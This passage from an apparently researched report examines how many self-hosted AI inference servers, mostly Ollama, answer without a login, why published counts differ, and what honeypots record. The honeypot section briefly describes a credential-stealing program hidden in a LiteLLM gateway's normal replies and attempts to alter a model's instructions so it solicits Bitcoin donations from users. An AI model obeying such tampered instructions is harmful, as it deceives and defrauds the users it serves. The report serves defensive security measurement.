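| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 80.5% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 0.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 14.0% |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 11.2% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 2.8% |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 353 | 10.2% |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 188 | 0.5% |

The study gives no overall rate. Scaling each sample up to the number of services found gives an estimate of about 133,000 services that answer without a login, or 43 per cent of those found for the 13 tools tested. Ollama accounts for 94 per cent of the 133,000, so an overall rate would mostly reflect Ollama's popularity.

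A low rate may have causes other than operators setting up logins. vLLM requires no key by default, yet only 10 of the 362 sampled services answered. Some may have gone offline since FOFA recorded them, and others may never have been vLLM servers. Domains with thousands of services often appeared to run vLLM, Jan or ComfyUI. The researchers attribute this to ready-made installations, but decoys or false matches could produce the same pattern.

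The detailed results for Ollama are also odd. About 75 per cent of the sampled servers listed their models, but only 2 per cent gave their version number. The researchers suggest that operators had restricted the version request, but Ollama has no login for either request, so a fault in the test seems at least as likely. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, again reported widespread unauthenticated access.

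A scan by the security company Intruder also found Ollama open far more often than Open WebUI, a chat page that requires user accounts by default. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, counted 1,652 Ollama servers without authentication among more than 5,200 (about 32 per cent), but only 24 Open WebUI installations among more than 12,000 (0.2 per cent). The two scans gave different results for Ollama, but in both, open installations were far rarer for Open WebUI. Differences between the people who install the two tools may explain part of the gap, since someone who sets up a chat page for colleagues has an obvious reason to want accounts.

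Mysterium VPN's researchers published a much bleaker figure in September 2026. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2 per cent, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate. The other 98 per cent were not necessarily open. If a "gate" means that the web server itself requires credentials, a tool like Open WebUI would not count as having one, because it sends an ordinary page before requiring the visitor to sign in. Mysterium sells a service that encrypts internet connections, so it benefits from concern about exposed ones.

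### Why counts of Ollama servers differ

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 300,000. Cyera gave the higher figure in its report on Bleeding Llama. Different counting methods probably explain most of the gap.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a project with Censys that repeatedly scanned for reachable Ollama servers. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* gives the total. A total from repeated scans counts every address that appeared at any time, so a server that gets a new address each month would count 12 times in a year, but only once in a single day's scan.

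*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, gives a single-day figure of about 25,000 servers, found by searching Shodan. LeakIX, which has its own scanner, published *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites both a Shodan search and a year-long study called *Ollama in the Wild*.

| Source of the count | Date or period | Ollama servers | Type of count |
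|---|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | April 2025 | 155,423 | FOFA's records |
| Cisco Talos | 2025 | About 1,100 | Shodan search |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Repeated scans | 175,000 | Every address seen |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | About 12,000 | Servers without a login |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | About 25,000 | Shodan search |
| Shodan, cited by Elzer and colleagues | September 2026 | Nearly 20,000 | Shodan search |
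| *Ollama in the Wild*, cited by Elzer and colleagues | 362 days | 152,137 | Every address seen |

The growth from 1,100 to 25,000 between the Talos and insecurestack searches is not a credible measure of new servers, because FOFA already had over 150,000 on record before either search. The April and September 2026 figures are easier to compare because they come from the same Shodan query, and they suggest a fall of about a fifth. Operators may have closed some servers, or Shodan may have changed how it scans.

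A reachable server is not always useful to an intruder. Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) reports that only about 20 per cent of the servers Talos found were hosting models that strangers could use. Tailscale sells private networking, so it has no obvious reason to understate the problem.

LeakIX argues that the exposed servers "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks", because many are at cloud companies. But the four largest hosts it names account for only about a third of its total, so the claim may not be true of the rest.

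### How often visitors probe an exposed service

Decoys record what happens once a service is reachable. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran decoys of 14 AI services on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first visitors arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the server.

The decoys received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, or about 430 requests a day. Most visitors were only checking what was there. Of the addresses, 71 per cent sent only one request, and many belonged to known scanning companies. Requests for a list of models or a service's front page made up 64 per cent of the total.

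In the most serious attack, three addresses sent 601 requests to the imitation LiteLLM gateway. Each request contained a program that would have searched a real machine for cloud credentials and keys to AI providers. The program would then have returned them inside the gateway's normal reply, so a filter on new outgoing connections would not have stopped the theft. Someone was evidently still developing the program, because a second version appeared three days after the first and also looked for Microsoft cloud and Kubernetes credentials.

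Hammouchi and Lenzini also planted false keys to see whether thieves would use them. Nobody did, but the researchers had not put the keys where thieves usually look. They describe the deployment as a test of their software and warn against drawing general conclusions from one server.

Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys that imitated only Ollama for the 84 days ending 20 September 2026. They recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, or about 870 per decoy each day. That average is misleading because a typical visitor sent two or three requests, while one sent more than 60,000 to a single type of decoy.

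| What visitors tried to do | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read information about the service or its models | About 230,800 | 79.4% |
| Run a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, upload, create or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of the prompts were trivial, such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?", and were probably meant to check whether the server worked. A few visitors tried to read private files, reach cloud credentials or install cryptocurrency-mining software. Some tried to change a model's instructions so that it would ask users for Bitcoin donations.

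The simpler decoy received 156,169 requests in a commercial cloud but 47,134 on a university network. About 65 per cent of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, so a single decoy would have missed many of them. Neither study shows how often such attacks succeed on real servers, because the decoys never run what visitors send.

### Looking for the effect of a new default

The best way to test a safer default would be to repeat the same scan before and after the change. No such scans seem to exist for Ray. They would not show much yet, because Ray's default tokens so far cover only local clusters, which outsiders usually cannot reach.

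Oligo Security's count of more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers predates the first default tokens. The FOFA study's count of 365 services does not contradict it, because the researchers searched for the page title of Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models, and would have missed most other Ray clusters.

Ollama can't be used for comparison either, because it has kept the same default. Changes in the number of exposed Ollama servers therefore reflect its popularity and what operators do, not a safer release.

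Jupyter provides better evidence because it has generated tokens by default since 2016. In the 2025 study, 53 of 379 sampled services answered without a login, but only to a request for the version number, which Jupyter gives to anyone. None of the 19 requests for files or running sessions succeeded. The other 326 services did not return even a version number, so they may have been offline or unrelated. With only 53 confirmed servers, none of them open, the true share of open servers could still be as high as about one in 20. The study also had no scan from before 2016 for comparison.

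### Why old versions stay in use

A new release has no effect on machines where it isn't installed. Companies often keep each program at a fixed version so that an update cannot break their work, and may start hundreds of servers from one saved container image. Even after an upgrade, a new protection can stay off if the operator's settings file explicitly disables it.

Scan results should include both the number and the share of open servers, because new servers that start with a safe version lower the share without fixing any old ones. Suppose that all 10,000 servers are open when a safer version appears. Each month, 5 per cent of the remaining old servers upgrade, and 1,000 new servers start with the safe version. After a year, about 5,400 of the original servers are still open, but they make up only about 25 per cent of the 22,000 now running.

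Scans can sometimes measure this delay directly, because Ollama and several other tools report their version to anyone who asks. Researchers could count the Ollama servers running versions older than 0.17.1, the release that fixed Bleeding Llama. None of the exposure studies above breaks down its results by version, so the evidence on deployed versions is mostly anecdotal. For example, one Jupyter server in the 2025 study reported version 5.5.0, which came out in 2018.

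*High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports that hundreds of exposed GPU servers were open to a flaw in DCGM Exporter, a program that supplies measurements from NVIDIA GPUs to monitoring systems. Attackers can begin using a flaw within hours or days of an advisory, so even a short delay in patching can leave servers open to attack.

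Version numbers can also make a server look more vulnerable than it is. The 2025 study found 7,242 services behind nginx 1.18.0 on Ubuntu, a web server version from 2020. Ubuntu adds security fixes to old versions without changing the main version number, so many of these servers may have had the fixes. Download statistics can make systems look safer than they are, because they show which versions people download but not which ones they still run.

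### What an outside scan cannot detect

An inference server in gVisor gives the same replies as one in an ordinary container, so a scan cannot show how many operators use sandboxes. Cloud companies could publish the share of their customers' workloads that run in gVisor or microVMs. Surveys and reports of break-ins could cover companies that run their own machines, but both depend on what those companies choose to disclose.

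A scan also cannot show whether a server loaded its model from pickle or safetensors, or whether it turned off a restricted loader. Hubs could help by publishing download counts for each file format, since existing figures count repositories or their total downloads. Researchers could also search public code for settings such as `weights_only=False`, but this would miss private code.

A version number sometimes indicates whether a system includes memory-safe code. For example, a LiteLLM gateway at version 1.110.0 or later has a router written in Rust. The version number is less useful for vLLM, whose Rust front end is optional, and it does not show which image decoder or GPU kernels handle a request. The component lists that the Cyber Resilience Act will require could provide more of this information, but manufacturers do not have to publish them.
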